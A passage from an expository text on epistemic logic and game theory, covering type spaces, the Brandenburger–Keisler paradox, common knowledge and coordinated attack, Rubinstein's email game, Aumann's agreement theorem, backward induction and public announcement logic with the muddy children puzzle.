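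The four-world model in which Bob left the room cannot be reduced. It also has two heads-up worlds, but Anne has access to a tails-up world only from the one where she hasn't looked, so the two belong in separate groups.

If we stop after n rounds, worlds in the same group satisfy the same formulas up to depth n. *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (2025) studies these depth-limited bisimulations. The first worlds in the two rows above stay in the same group for n − 1 rounds and separate in round n.

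The language also determines whether two worlds can safely be merged. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two bisimilar models that differ in what Anne and Bob would know if they pooled their information. The operators K_a and K_b cannot express this difference, but an operator for pooled knowledge can.

### Types in game theory

Economists arrived at the same problem through games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs, of one another's beliefs about payoffs, and so on. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi proposed representing this regress compactly by giving each player a set of types. Each type has a probability distribution over whatever the player is unsure of and over the other players' types. Those types have distributions of their own, so we can work out a player's beliefs of every order from the player's type.

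The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a small case. Anne has one type and Bob has two. Bob's type 1 is certain that Anne will play up, and his type 2 gives up a probability of 0.2. Anne's probabilities are:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is type 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob is type 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Her first-order belief is that Bob will play left with probability 0.9. Her second-order belief is that Bob is equally likely to be certain that she will play up or to think there is only a 20 percent chance that she will.

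The table combines Bob's types with his actions because Anne needs to judge whether his choice suits his beliefs. Suppose that both players receive 3 if they play up and left, 1 if they play down and right, and nothing otherwise. Type 1 should play left. Type 2 expects 0.6 from left and 0.8 from right, so he should play right. Adding Anne's probabilities for these two cases gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 as her probability that Bob chooses rationally. Her separate probabilities for his action and his type would not be enough to calculate this.

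We can turn any type space into a possible-worlds model. Each world specifies everyone's type and action, and a player's links connect the worlds in which that player has the same type and action. We then add the probabilities to the model.

Probabilities can express degrees of belief, which the operator B_a cannot. Anne does not believe that Bob will play left, because she has not ruled out right, but an epistemic model without probabilities cannot represent how unlikely she thinks right is. Without those probabilities, she cannot calculate expected payoffs.

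With probabilities, one can also build a type space that contains all the others. First-order beliefs are distributions over the basic facts, second-order beliefs are distributions over the basic facts and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. Each level must agree with the levels below it, and the players must be certain that this holds for one another too. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that, under certain topological assumptions, such a hierarchy determines a single distribution over the basic facts and the other player's entire hierarchy. Each hierarchy can therefore serve as a type, and the set of all these hierarchies is the universal type space.

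Epistemic models without probabilities have no such universal model. The difficulty arises with infinite lists of statements. Even if Anne considers it possible, for each n, that the first n statements are all true, she may or may not consider it possible that *all* of them are true. With probabilities, her beliefs about the first n statements for every n determine her belief about the whole list, because the probability that all are true is the limit of the probabilities that the first n are. The negative result also depends on how finely we distinguish beliefs. If we distinguish them only by finite formulas, we can build a model with a world for every maximal consistent set of those formulas.

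A type space contains no sentences, and it represents a belief simply as a set of states. A formal language lets us ask what follows from a description, prove it from axioms, and compare models by the formulas they satisfy. It also lets us ask which beliefs the players themselves could formulate.

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Could a model contain every belief that its own language can express? Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, published in 2006, proved that for some languages it could not. Their argument concerns this description:

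Anne believes that Bob assumes that Anne believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Bob *believes* φ if φ is true at every state he considers possible. He *assumes* φ if he believes it and also considers possible every state where φ is true.

Let C be the innermost claim, "Anne believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The description is then "Anne believes that Bob assumes C". Is C true?

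1. Suppose that C is true. Anne can introspect, so she believes C. She also believes that C is what Bob assumes, and therefore that his assumption is right. Since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that it is wrong, so C is false.
2. Suppose that C is false. Anne does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, and by introspection she believes that she doesn't. So she believes that C is false. Since she believes that C is what Bob assumes, she believes that his assumption is wrong, so C is true.

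Either answer leads to a contradiction, so nobody can have the beliefs described.

The formal proof does not use introspection. Call a state x of Anne's *diagonal* if, in every state of Bob's that she considers possible at x, Bob rules out x. Suppose that at x Anne believes that Bob assumes she is in a diagonal state. If x is diagonal, take any state of Bob's that she considers possible. There Bob considers every diagonal state possible, including x, but he also rules out x, which is a contradiction. If x is not diagonal, then Bob does not rule out x in some state that she considers possible. But there he considers only diagonal states possible, so x must be diagonal, which is again a contradiction. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) discuss the argument in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* as a two-person version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

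Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement about one player is true in some state, there is a state in which the other player assumes it. They show that in a complete model some state of Anne's would be diagonal. There would then be a state in which Bob assumes that Anne is in a diagonal state. Since "Bob assumes that Anne is in a diagonal state" would be true in that state, Anne would have to assume it in some state, and hence believe it. The proof above rules that out, so no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", applied to the model's own links. If the players can use the analyst's language, there are statements they can consider but cannot assume. Enlarging the model does not help, because the theorem also applies to the larger model.

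The impossibility arises only when a model must be complete for both players. A model is easy to make complete on one side, by giving Anne a type for every non-empty set of Bob's states. The impossibility also depends on negation. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but without "not". In that language the players cannot express that Anne is in a diagonal state.

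Finally, the paradox depends on "assumes". If each possible statement only has to be *believed* by some type, a suitable model exists. With infinitely many states, we can give each player one type for every state of the other player, and let that type consider only that state possible. If a statement is true in some state, the type that considers only that state possible believes it. K_a and B_a on their own cannot express "assumes", so the paradox does not arise in the language of ordinary epistemic logic.

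## Common knowledge, coordination and games

Whether a group can act together often depends on what its members know about one another's knowledge. Epistemic logic therefore adds operators for groups. For a group G of agents:

- E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ. It is short for the conjunction of K_a φ for every agent a in G.
- E_G^k φ stacks k of these operators, so E_G² φ means that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ.
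- C_G φ means that φ is *common knowledge* in G: E_G φ, E_G² φ, E_G³ φ and so on are all true.
- D_G φ means that G has *distributed knowledge* of φ: someone who knew everything the members know would know φ.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use these operators to analyse networks of computers. They point out that the operators can be ordered by strength. Common knowledge of φ implies every E_G^k φ, each E_G^{k+1} φ implies E_G^k φ, E_G φ implies D_G φ, and D_G φ implies φ. If all the processors share one memory and know only what is in it, the operators are equivalent.

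D_G φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world that all members of G consider possible there. In the three-card example, each player considers two deals possible, but the actual deal is the only one that both consider possible. So they have distributed knowledge of the whole deal, although neither player knows it alone.

### When everyone knows but it is not common knowledge

In the coin example, Anne has looked at the coin openly and seen heads. She then leaves the room, and Bob peeks while she is out. When she returns, she cannot tell whether he peeked. Both now know h, so E h is true (we can drop the subscript when G contains everyone). But Anne considers possible a world in which Bob did not peek, and in that world Bob considers tails possible. So K_a K_b h is false, and E² h is false too.

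This suggests a truth clause for common knowledge. The formula C_G φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from w by a chain of one or more links, each belonging to some member of G. In the example, a link for Anne followed by a link for Bob leads to a world with tails up, so h is not common knowledge. It is still common knowledge that Anne knows which side is up, because she knows it in all four worlds.

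No formula built from K_a and K_b alone can replace C. Whether a formula is true at a world depends only on the worlds within as many steps as the formula's depth, and in the rows of worlds described earlier, the one world where p is true can be farther away than any given depth.

Whether a fact is common knowledge or just known to everyone can decide what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt only if at least three people take part. Each person knows only their neighbours' thresholds. If the four stand in a square, everyone can see that three people are willing, but no one revolts. Person 1 cannot see person 3, who stands opposite. If person 3 were unwilling, person 2 would see only one willing neighbour and stay at home, so person 1 cannot count on person 2 to join. If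 three of the four are all neighbours of one another, their willingness is common knowledge among them, and those three can revolt.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

An infinite conjunction is not a formula of the language, and no one could check it item by item. The alternative is to characterize common knowledge by an equivalence:

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ)

In other words, φ is common knowledge when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. The equivalence doesn't define C on its own, because other formulas X, such as a contradiction or C_G(φ ∧ ψ), also satisfy X ↔ E_G(φ ∧ X). But every such X implies C_G φ, so C_G φ is the weakest solution, or the *greatest fixed point*.

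A rule of inference accompanies the equivalence. If φ → E_G(φ ∧ ψ) is true throughout a model, then so is φ → C_G ψ. To see why, suppose φ is true at a world w. Then φ and ψ are both true at every world one link away. Since φ is true there, both are also true two links away, and so on along every chain. By this rule, a public event can create infinitely many levels of knowledge at once if, whenever it happens, everyone knows that it has happened and what follows from it.

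If we use belief links instead of knowledge links, the same clause defines *common belief*. Common belief can be false, since chains of belief links need not lead back to the actual world.

Several people arrived at the idea separately. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 report, which he published in 1969. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account in his book *Convention* (1969). In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann defined common knowledge using partitions and proved that his definition agrees with the infinite list.

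Lewis defined common knowledge in terms of reasons to believe, and later regretted the word "knowledge" because what is commonly known in his sense need not be true. In his account, common knowledge of φ rests on some public state of affairs, such as an announcement. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement took place, and the announcement gives everyone reason to believe φ and to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it took place. If people also share standards of reasoning, then everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe φ, and so on for every higher level. Lewis regarded these levels as a chain of implications, not as steps that anyone actually thinks through.

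### The coordinated attack problem

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described a problem about two generals camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at once, they win, but if only one attacks, that army loses. They have no agreed plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The problem is to determine when they can attack if every message happens to get through.

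General A sends B the message "Let's attack at dawn". It arrives, and so does B's acknowledgement. As with the emails about dinner, each delivery adds one level of nesting. A now knows that B knows about the proposal, but B does not know that A knows this.

The generals can reach E^k for any k if enough messages arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that this is never enough, in two steps.

The first step shows that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules that never let one attack alone, and both are attacking. A's rules depend only on A's own history and clock, so A also attacks in every situation that A cannot tell apart from this one. Since the rules never let one general attack alone, B attacks in those situations too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument B knows it. Therefore, whenever both attack, both know it, and by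 the rule of inference above, their attack is common knowledge.

The second step shows that messages cannot produce this common knowledge. A night is *silent* if no message arrives. Halpern and Moses compare any night with a silent night that begins the same way and has the same clock readings. They prove, by induction on the number of deliveries, that exactly the same facts are common knowledge on both nights at any given hour.

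1. If there are no deliveries, the generals' histories are the same as on the silent night, so the same facts are common knowledge.
2. Suppose the claim is true for up to k deliveries, and consider a night with k + 1. The sender of the last message to arrive has no evidence that it arrived, and so considers possible a night on which it got lost. On that other night there were at most k deliveries, so the same facts are common knowledge as on the silent night. But a link for the sender joins the two nights, which means that the same worlds are reachable from both. So the same facts are common knowledge on both.

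If no message is delivered, the generals do not attack, because they had no plan. An attack is therefore not common knowledge in that case, so by the second step it is never common knowledge, and by the first step it never happens. Even after seventeen deliveries, a chain of links leads back to the case where the first messenger disappeared.

The result does not apply to facts that don't depend on communication. If the generals share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. But reliable delivery alone does not solve the problem, because the second step still works if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

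Even a small uncertainty about delivery time can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a computer sends a message that arrives either immediately or after exactly d seconds. The sender has to wait d seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver, who may have received it immediately, has to wait d seconds after its arrival to be sure that the sender is sure. Since the message may have taken d seconds to arrive, the sender can't be sure that this wait is over until 2d seconds after sending. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another d seconds, so the sending never becomes common knowledge. If the message always takes exactly d seconds, or if the computers share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, the sending becomes common knowledge after d seconds.

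### Can people have common knowledge?

Halpern and Moses accept that, strictly speaking, people can't acquire new common knowledge, because listeners never take in an announcement at exactly the same instant. They still consider the concept useful, since a model that ignores tiny differences in timing may be accurate enough for the purpose. For the many tasks that don't require perfect simultaneity, they also define a weaker state in which everyone comes to know φ within some fixed interval, everyone comes to know this fact within such an interval, and so on. A broadcast that reaches everyone within the interval can produce this state.

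Harvey Lederman raised a more general doubt in 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall, and it seems obvious that they have common knowledge that the mast is over 100 cm. But Alice cannot rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, Bob cannot rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to 100. This resembles Williamson's argument about the tree, but rejecting axiom 4 does not help here. Even if each person knows exactly how the mast looks to them, so that S5 holds, the chain still reaches 100 by alternating between the two people. Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know of gaps in the range of possibilities. If Alice and Bob knew that someone had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain could not start. That reply covers many ordinary cases, but not those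 where the possible values form a continuous range.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that people who only weigh risks can fail to coordinate in the same way as the generals, who insist on certainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the game as a dinner plan between two people, here called Anne and Bob. A chef works at a restaurant's uptown branch with probability 0.51 and at its downtown branch with probability 0.49. Anne and Bob each get 2 if both go to the chef's branch and 0 if both go to the other. If they go to different branches, the one who goes uptown gets 0 and the one who goes downtown gets −4 because of the parking fee. Only Anne learns where the chef is. If he is downtown, her computer emails Bob's, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with a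 small probability ε, so the exchange eventually ends.

If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could always meet him and get 2 each. Instead, they both go uptown every time, however many messages have arrived. The proof works upwards from the shortest exchange:

1. If the chef is uptown, Anne never does worse by going uptown, so suppose she does.
2. Suppose Bob has received nothing. Probably the chef is uptown, since the alternative is that he is downtown and the first email got lost. So Bob expects Anne to be uptown with probability over one half. Going downtown would then give him less than 0 on average, whereas going uptown never gives less than 0. So he goes uptown.
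3. Suppose Anne has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is more likely, and in that case Bob has received nothing and goes uptown. Going downtown would cost her more than 1 on average, so she goes uptown.

Step 3 repeats without end. Whoever is waiting for a confirmation always thinks their own last message is more likely to have been lost than the reply. If their message was lost, the other person goes uptown, by the previous step. So each diner gets 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average, the same as without email.

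Rubinstein found this hard to accept. Most people would go downtown after seeing seventeen confirmations on the screen. Lederman favours the explanation that real people don't have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one diner thinks it likely enough that the other is someone who will simply go downtown, both will go after a few messages.

### Approximate common belief

A different reply is that counting levels is the wrong way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) keeps all the levels and weakens each one. An agent *p-believes* a proposition φ if she gives it a probability of at least p. The proposition is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

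Common p-belief also has a finite test. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. A proposition φ is common p-belief at a world exactly when that world belongs to some p-evident event throughout which everyone p-believes φ.

Suppose we switch off the confirmations in the email game, so that Anne's computer sends one message and Bob's never replies. When Bob receives the message, he is certain that he has, and Anne gives this probability 1 − ε. So the event that he receives it is (1 − ε)-evident, and when it occurs, it is common (1 − ε)-belief that the chef is downtown. That is enough for the two to meet there if ε is less than one third. If Bob goes downtown whenever he gets the email, Anne expects 2(1 − ε) − 4ε = 2 − 6ε from going downtown, which is then better than 0.

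Each confirmation between the computers gives the players another level of knowledge but leaves them far short of common p-belief. We can order the outcomes by the number of messages that arrive. At each outcome after the first, one player cannot tell it from the outcome just before it and thinks the earlier one more likely. Any event in which the chef is always downtown has a shortest exchange, and the outcome just before that exchange lies outside the event. At the shortest exchange, one player therefore gives the event a probability below one half. So even after a hundred messages, the chef's being downtown is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

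Coordination can depend more on how messages are arranged than on how many are sent. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way. If each email may get lost independently of the other, the calculation for Anne now applies to both players, and they can meet downtown although neither knows that the other's email arrived.

How high p has to be depends on the stakes. If someone who goes downtown alone loses L instead of 4, going is worth the risk only if the probability of meeting is at least L/(L + 2). For L = 4 this is two thirds, and for L = 1,000 it is about 0.998. Guaranteeing that no general ever attacks alone requires p = 1, but generals who accept a small risk can coordinate with a lower p.

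Whether people can commit to a plan also matters. Monderer and Samet show that even with confirmations, the plan "meet where the chef is" is nearly optimal in advance if ε is small. Suppose ε is 0.01, and Bob goes downtown whenever he receives an email. Anne would gain only about 0.01 on average by deciding beforehand to stay uptown if no confirmation arrives, because that situation is rare. But once she is in it, staying uptown is better by about 1, so the plan fails if she reconsiders then.

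### Agreeing to disagree

Common knowledge also limits how far people's opinions can differ. Suppose Anne and Bob start with the same *prior*, a probability distribution over the worlds. Each then learns which cell of their own partition contains the actual world, and updates to a *posterior*, the prior conditional on that cell. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for some event X are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal.

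To prove this, let P be the set of all worlds reachable from the actual one. P is a union of Anne's cells, and since her posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value q in each of them. So within each of her cells, the prior probability of X is q times the prior probability of the cell. If we add these up, the prior probability of X within P is q times the prior probability of P. P is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same calculation with his posterior r gives r times the prior probability of P. Therefore q = r.

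Mutual knowledge of posteriors does not guarantee agreement, even when agents share a prior. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely worlds, 1 to 4, and the actual world is 1. Anne's information cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and X is the event {1, 4}. Anne's posterior for X is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob considers world 3 possible, and in world 3 Anne would consider world 4 possible, where Bob's posterior is 1. So Bob does not know that Anne knows his posterior.

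If they now announce their posteriors in turn, the disagreement disappears. Bob says "1/3", which rules out world 4 for everyone. Anne then says "1/2". In world 3 she would now be certain that X is false, so her announcement rules out world 3 as well, and Bob moves to 1/2. Aumann remarks that such exchanges continue until the posteriors are equal.

Aumann considers the possibility that people often disagree publicly because they have different priors. Harsanyi had argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only if their information differs. Aumann thinks his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect one another's opinions still disagree. But he doesn't think the evidence is conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors of judgement, like those Tversky and Kahneman had documented.

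A shared prior is not enough for the theorem. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update by conditioning on what they learn, that they know what they know, and that they learn only truths. He constructs counterexamples by weakening each assumption.

A change to Aumann's example shows how the first can fail. World 4 is split into worlds 4 and 5, so that Anne's second cell is {3, 4, 5} and Bob's is {4, 5}, and X is still {1, 4}. The shared prior gives worlds 1 to 5 weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 2 : 1, but in worlds 4 and 5 Bob has a different prior, which makes world 5 twice as likely as world 4. In every world, Anne's posterior for X is then 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, so both posteriors are common knowledge. In the actual world, 1, Anne and Bob share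 a prior and have updated on it correctly, yet they still disagree. The theorem does not apply because it is not common knowledge that they share a prior. Bob cannot rule out that Anne thinks he might have a different one.

Lederman argues that Harsanyi's reasoning supports only the claim that rational people share a prior. The claim that they have common knowledge of which prior they share is much stronger, and it is probably true of few real groups. Public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against shared priors than it first appears. The agreement theorem weakens gradually when common knowledge fails. If the posteriors are only common p-belief but the other assumptions hold, they can differ by at most 1 − p.

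### Describing a game in the language

To describe a game, we use one atom for each strategy of each player, such as e for "Bob plays e". At each world, exactly one of a player's strategy atoms is true, and the player believes it, since players know their own choices. Beliefs about other players' choices may be false, so the usual logic is KD45. Each player a also has an atom for "a is rational". The payoffs are not expressed in the language, but they determine the worlds where this atom is true.

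Bonanno (2015), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, uses a weak standard of rationality. A choice is irrational only if some alternative would give a higher payoff at every world the player considers possible. His example has four strategies for each player. Anne chooses a row and Bob a column, and Anne's payoff is listed first.

| | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
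| **1** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **2** | 5, 4 | 6, 3 | 0, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **3** | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 6, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **4** | 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |

We can express irrationality as a formula. Row 1 gives Anne a higher payoff than row 3 against both e and f, so choosing row 3 is irrational for her if she believes that e or f holds, written B_a(e ∨ f). In a finite game, we can list every such case, so the atom for rationality abbreviates a longer formula.

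Choosing column h is irrational for Bob whatever he believes, because g *strictly dominates* it, meaning that g gives him a higher payoff against every row. Once we delete h, row 3 dominates row 4. Deleting row 4 makes f dominate g, and deleting g makes row 1 dominate row 3. Deleting row 3 leaves rows 1 and 2 and columns e and f, where no strategy dominates another. This procedure is called the *iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies*.

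Bonanno proves that the surviving strategies are exactly those that players can choose when there is common belief in rationality. In one direction, common belief in rationality means that the players are rational at every reachable world, so no one plays a dominated strategy at any of them. The players therefore believe that no one will play one, which makes the strategies eliminated in the second round irrational too, and so on through every round. Since players are right about their own choices, the conclusion also holds at the actual world.

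A few levels of belief in rationality are not enough. Suppose Bob plays g because he believes that Anne will play row 4, and that she will play it because she expects him to play h. Bob's choice is rational, and he believes that Anne is rational, since row 4 is her best reply to h. But h is never a rational choice for him, so he must believe that Anne expects him to play irrationally. If Bob also believes that Anne believes he is rational, he can no longer justify g this way, and g is eliminated in the third round.

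For the other direction, a single model works for all four surviving pairs. In this model, Anne expects e when she plays row 1 and f when she plays row 2. Bob expects row 2 when he plays e and row 1 when he plays f. Each choice is the best reply to what the player expects, so both players are rational at every world, and their rationality is common belief. But at every world one of them is wrong about the other's choice. If Anne plays row 1 and Bob plays e, for example, Bob expects row 2. None of the four pairs is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each choice is the best reply to the other player's actual choice. Common belief in rationality therefore doesn't imply equilibrium, which would also require the players to be right about each other's choices.

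If players assign probabilities to what their opponent will do and maximize their expected payoff, the procedure also eliminates a strategy when a random mixture of other strategies has a higher expected payoff against everything the opponent might do.

### The dispute over backward induction

When players move in turn and see each other's moves, game theorists often use *backward induction*. They work out the best choice at the last move, then at the move before, and so on back to the start. In 1995 Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome, but Stalnaker showed that this does not hold under his own account of rationality.

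Anne and Bob play a game with at most three moves. Anne moves first and can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives both 1, or continue. If he continues, Anne can stop, which gives both 0, or continue, which gives both 3. By backward induction, Anne would continue at the last move, so Bob should continue, and so should Anne at the start, which gives both players 3.

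In Stalnaker's kind of model, it is common knowledge that Anne stops immediately. She does so because she knows that Bob would stop if he got to move, which would give her only 1. Stopping could be rational for Bob. As things are, he knows that Anne would continue at the last move. But if he got to move, she would have done something he was certain she would not do, and which looks like a mistake. He might then doubt that she would choose well at the last move, and take the safe 1. On this reading, every choice is rational in the circumstances in which the player would make it, and this is common knowledge, yet the game ends at the first move.

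Aumann judges Bob's choice by what Bob knows in the actual world, including that Anne would continue at the end. By that standard, stopping is irrational, and Aumann's proof is valid. Both theorems are correct, and in 2001 Halpern traced the disagreement to two readings of "if Bob's turn were to come, he would choose rationally".

Accessibility relations alone are not enough to choose between Aumann's reading and Stalnaker's. The links from the actual world represent what Bob knows there, including that his turn will not come. The modeller has to add, for each world and each point in the game, what would be the case if play reached that point. Aumann's reading suits players who treat a surprising move as a slip with no bearing on later moves, while Stalnaker's suits players who treat it as evidence about the person who made it.

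Other critics of backward induction, including Cristina Bicchieri, argue that adding levels of knowledge can make the outcome of a game harder to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her proof that a limited amount of nested knowledge is sufficient for backward induction, provided that each player is rational, knows the game, and knows what the next player to move will know. With only this limited knowledge, a player who faces an unexpected move can explain it by supposing that the other player lacked some higher-order knowledge. Common knowledge rules out that explanation, so it becomes unclear what she should expect next.

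## How events change what agents know

An epistemic model describes what agents know at one moment. When Anne looked under the cup, we had to update the coin model by hand, removing two of her links. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) adds operators for events to the language and gives rules for computing the updated model from the previous model and the event.

### Public announcements

In a public announcement, all the agents hear the same true statement, and it is common knowledge that they hear it. Jan Plaza published the first logic of such announcements in 1989. To announce φ, we delete every world where φ is false, along with the links to and from it. Write M|φ for the model that remains. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after the announcement of φ, and its truth clause is:

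- M, w ⊨ [φ!]ψ exactly if φ is false at w or M|φ, w ⊨ ψ.

Nobody can truthfully announce φ at a world where it is false, so at such a world [φ!]ψ is true for every ψ.

Suppose neither Anne nor Bob has looked at the coin, so neither can tell w (heads up) from v (tails up). If a bystander calls out "heads", we delete v, and it becomes common knowledge that the coin is heads up. We would get the same model if Anne and Bob lifted the cup and looked together. As Baltag and colleagues note, the model does not record where information came from.

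People can learn more from a statement when they know who made it. A sincere speaker says only what she knows, so if Anne says φ, we should model this as an announcement of K_a φ, meaning that Anne knows φ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Anne and Bob each hold a red or white card and see only their own. Anne says, "We don't both have white cards." If true, this rules out only the deal in which both cards are white. But Anne can know it only if her own card is red, so announcing that she knows it rules out both deals in which her card is white, and Bob learns that her card is red.

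### Rewriting formulas without announcements

We can work out what an agent will know after an announcement from what she knows before it. The reduction axiom for knowledge is:

[φ!]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a[φ!]ψ)

The announcement removes the worlds where φ was false from those agent a considers possible. She then knows ψ exactly when ψ is true at every remaining world. K_a[φ!]ψ expresses the same condition before the announcement, because [φ!]ψ is automatically true at the worlds that the announcement deletes.

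The condition "φ →" covers worlds where φ is false. At v the coin lies tails up, so nobody can truthfully announce h, and [h!]K_b ¬h is therefore vacuously true. But K_b[h!]¬h is false at v, because Bob considers w possible, and at w the coin still lies heads up after the announcement.

The other reduction axioms deal with atoms, negation and conjunction:

- [φ!]p ↔ (φ → p)
- [φ!]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[φ!]ψ)
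- [φ!](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ!]ψ ∧ [φ!]χ)

The axioms move an announcement further inside the formula until it reaches an atom and disappears. For example, [h!]K_b h becomes h → K_b[h!]h, and then h → K_b(h → h), which is valid. If a formula contains several announcements, we start with the innermost. Every formula with announcements is therefore equivalent to one without them, so announcements add no expressive power to the basic language. However, the rewritten formula may be much longer.

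This changes once the language includes common knowledge. After φ is announced, whether ψ is common knowledge depends only on chains of links that stay within the φ-worlds. Before the announcement, whether Cψ is true depends on every chain, including those through worlds that the announcement would delete.

In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) prove that some statements about what holds after an announcement cannot be expressed by any formula without announcements. They use two models with one agent, whose links all run one way. In the first model, the links form a large ring. The atom q is true at a single world, and p is true everywhere except at a world on the far side of the ring. From the world just after the q-world, the only way back to the q-world goes through the world where p is false, so announcing p cuts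 the route. The second model adds another loop through the q-world, with p true all the way round. From a world on that loop, the q-world can still be reached after the announcement.

The formula [p!]C¬q is therefore true at the starting world in the ring and false at the starting world in the model with two loops. A formula without announcements has the same truth value at both starting worlds if the loops are long enough. Its knowledge operators depend only on worlds within a limited number of steps, and C cannot distinguish the starting worlds because in both models every world is reachable from every other.

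Reduction becomes possible again if we add an operator for *relativized* common knowledge, which holds when every chain that passes only through φ-worlds ends at a ψ-world.

### The muddy children

Three children, Anne, Bob and Carol, have been playing outside. Anne and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and Carol doesn't. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows if they are muddy. The children answer at the same time. They are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of this except who is muddy is common knowledge.

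We can write each world as three digits for Anne, Bob and Carol, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 110. A child cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit.

| Stage | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| After he speaks | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| After one round of silence | 011, 101, 110, 111 |
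| After Anne and Bob answer in the second round | 110 |

The father's statement deletes 000. If the actual world were 100, Anne would now see two clean foreheads and know that she was muddy. Likewise, Bob would know at 010 and Carol at 001. When nobody answers, the silence works as a public announcement that nobody knows, which deletes these three worlds.

In the second round, Anne sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean. Only worlds 110 and 010 fit what she sees, and 010 has already been ruled out, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way. Carol still considers both 110 and 111 possible. At 111 nobody could answer yet, so when Anne and Bob do, she learns that she is clean. In general, if k children are muddy, they find out in round k.

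In the version that Baltag, Moss and Solecki discuss, only Anne and Bob say that they don't know. Carol would have known in world 001, so her silence leaves that world possible, and five worlds remain instead of four.

At 110, each of the three children can see mud, so they all know the fact m, that someone is muddy, before their father says so. But Anne does not know that Bob knows m, because she considers 010 possible, and at 010 Bob would see two clean foreheads and consider 000 possible. The father's statement makes m common knowledge. Without it, no child would know whether they were muddy at any of the eight worlds, so their silence would eliminate no worlds, however often he asked. Whispering m to each child in secret would achieve just as little. If all three children were muddy, everyone would already know that everyone knows m. The announcement would add the third level, that everyone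 knows that everyone knows that everyone knows m, and every level above it.

Admitting ignorance can also inform someone in a single step. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conference chair has forgotten whether a colleague's paper was accepted but knows that his secretary has phoned every author whose paper was rejected. The colleague asks him, "Do you know whether my paper has been accepted?" If it had been rejected, she would not need to ask, so the chair now knows that it was accepted.

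For any fixed number of children, we can state that they find out after a certain number of rounds. To state the general claim that someone always knows after enough rounds of silence, we need an operator for repeating an announcement. Baltag and colleagues report that Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss showed that adding this operator makes the logic undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid.

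### True announcements that make themselves false

In the first round, it is true that nobody knows whether they are muddy. Once this is public, it is false, because Anne and Bob now know. A simpler case needs only one listener. Suppose Anne tells Bob, "I play the cello, and you don't know that I do":

p ∧ ¬K_b p

Suppose Anne tells Bob, "p is true, but you don't know it." Before she speaks, Bob considers two worlds possible, one where p is true and one where it is false. Her sentence is true only in the first, so the announcement eliminates the second. Bob now knows p, which makes the sentence false, so Anne could not truthfully repeat it.

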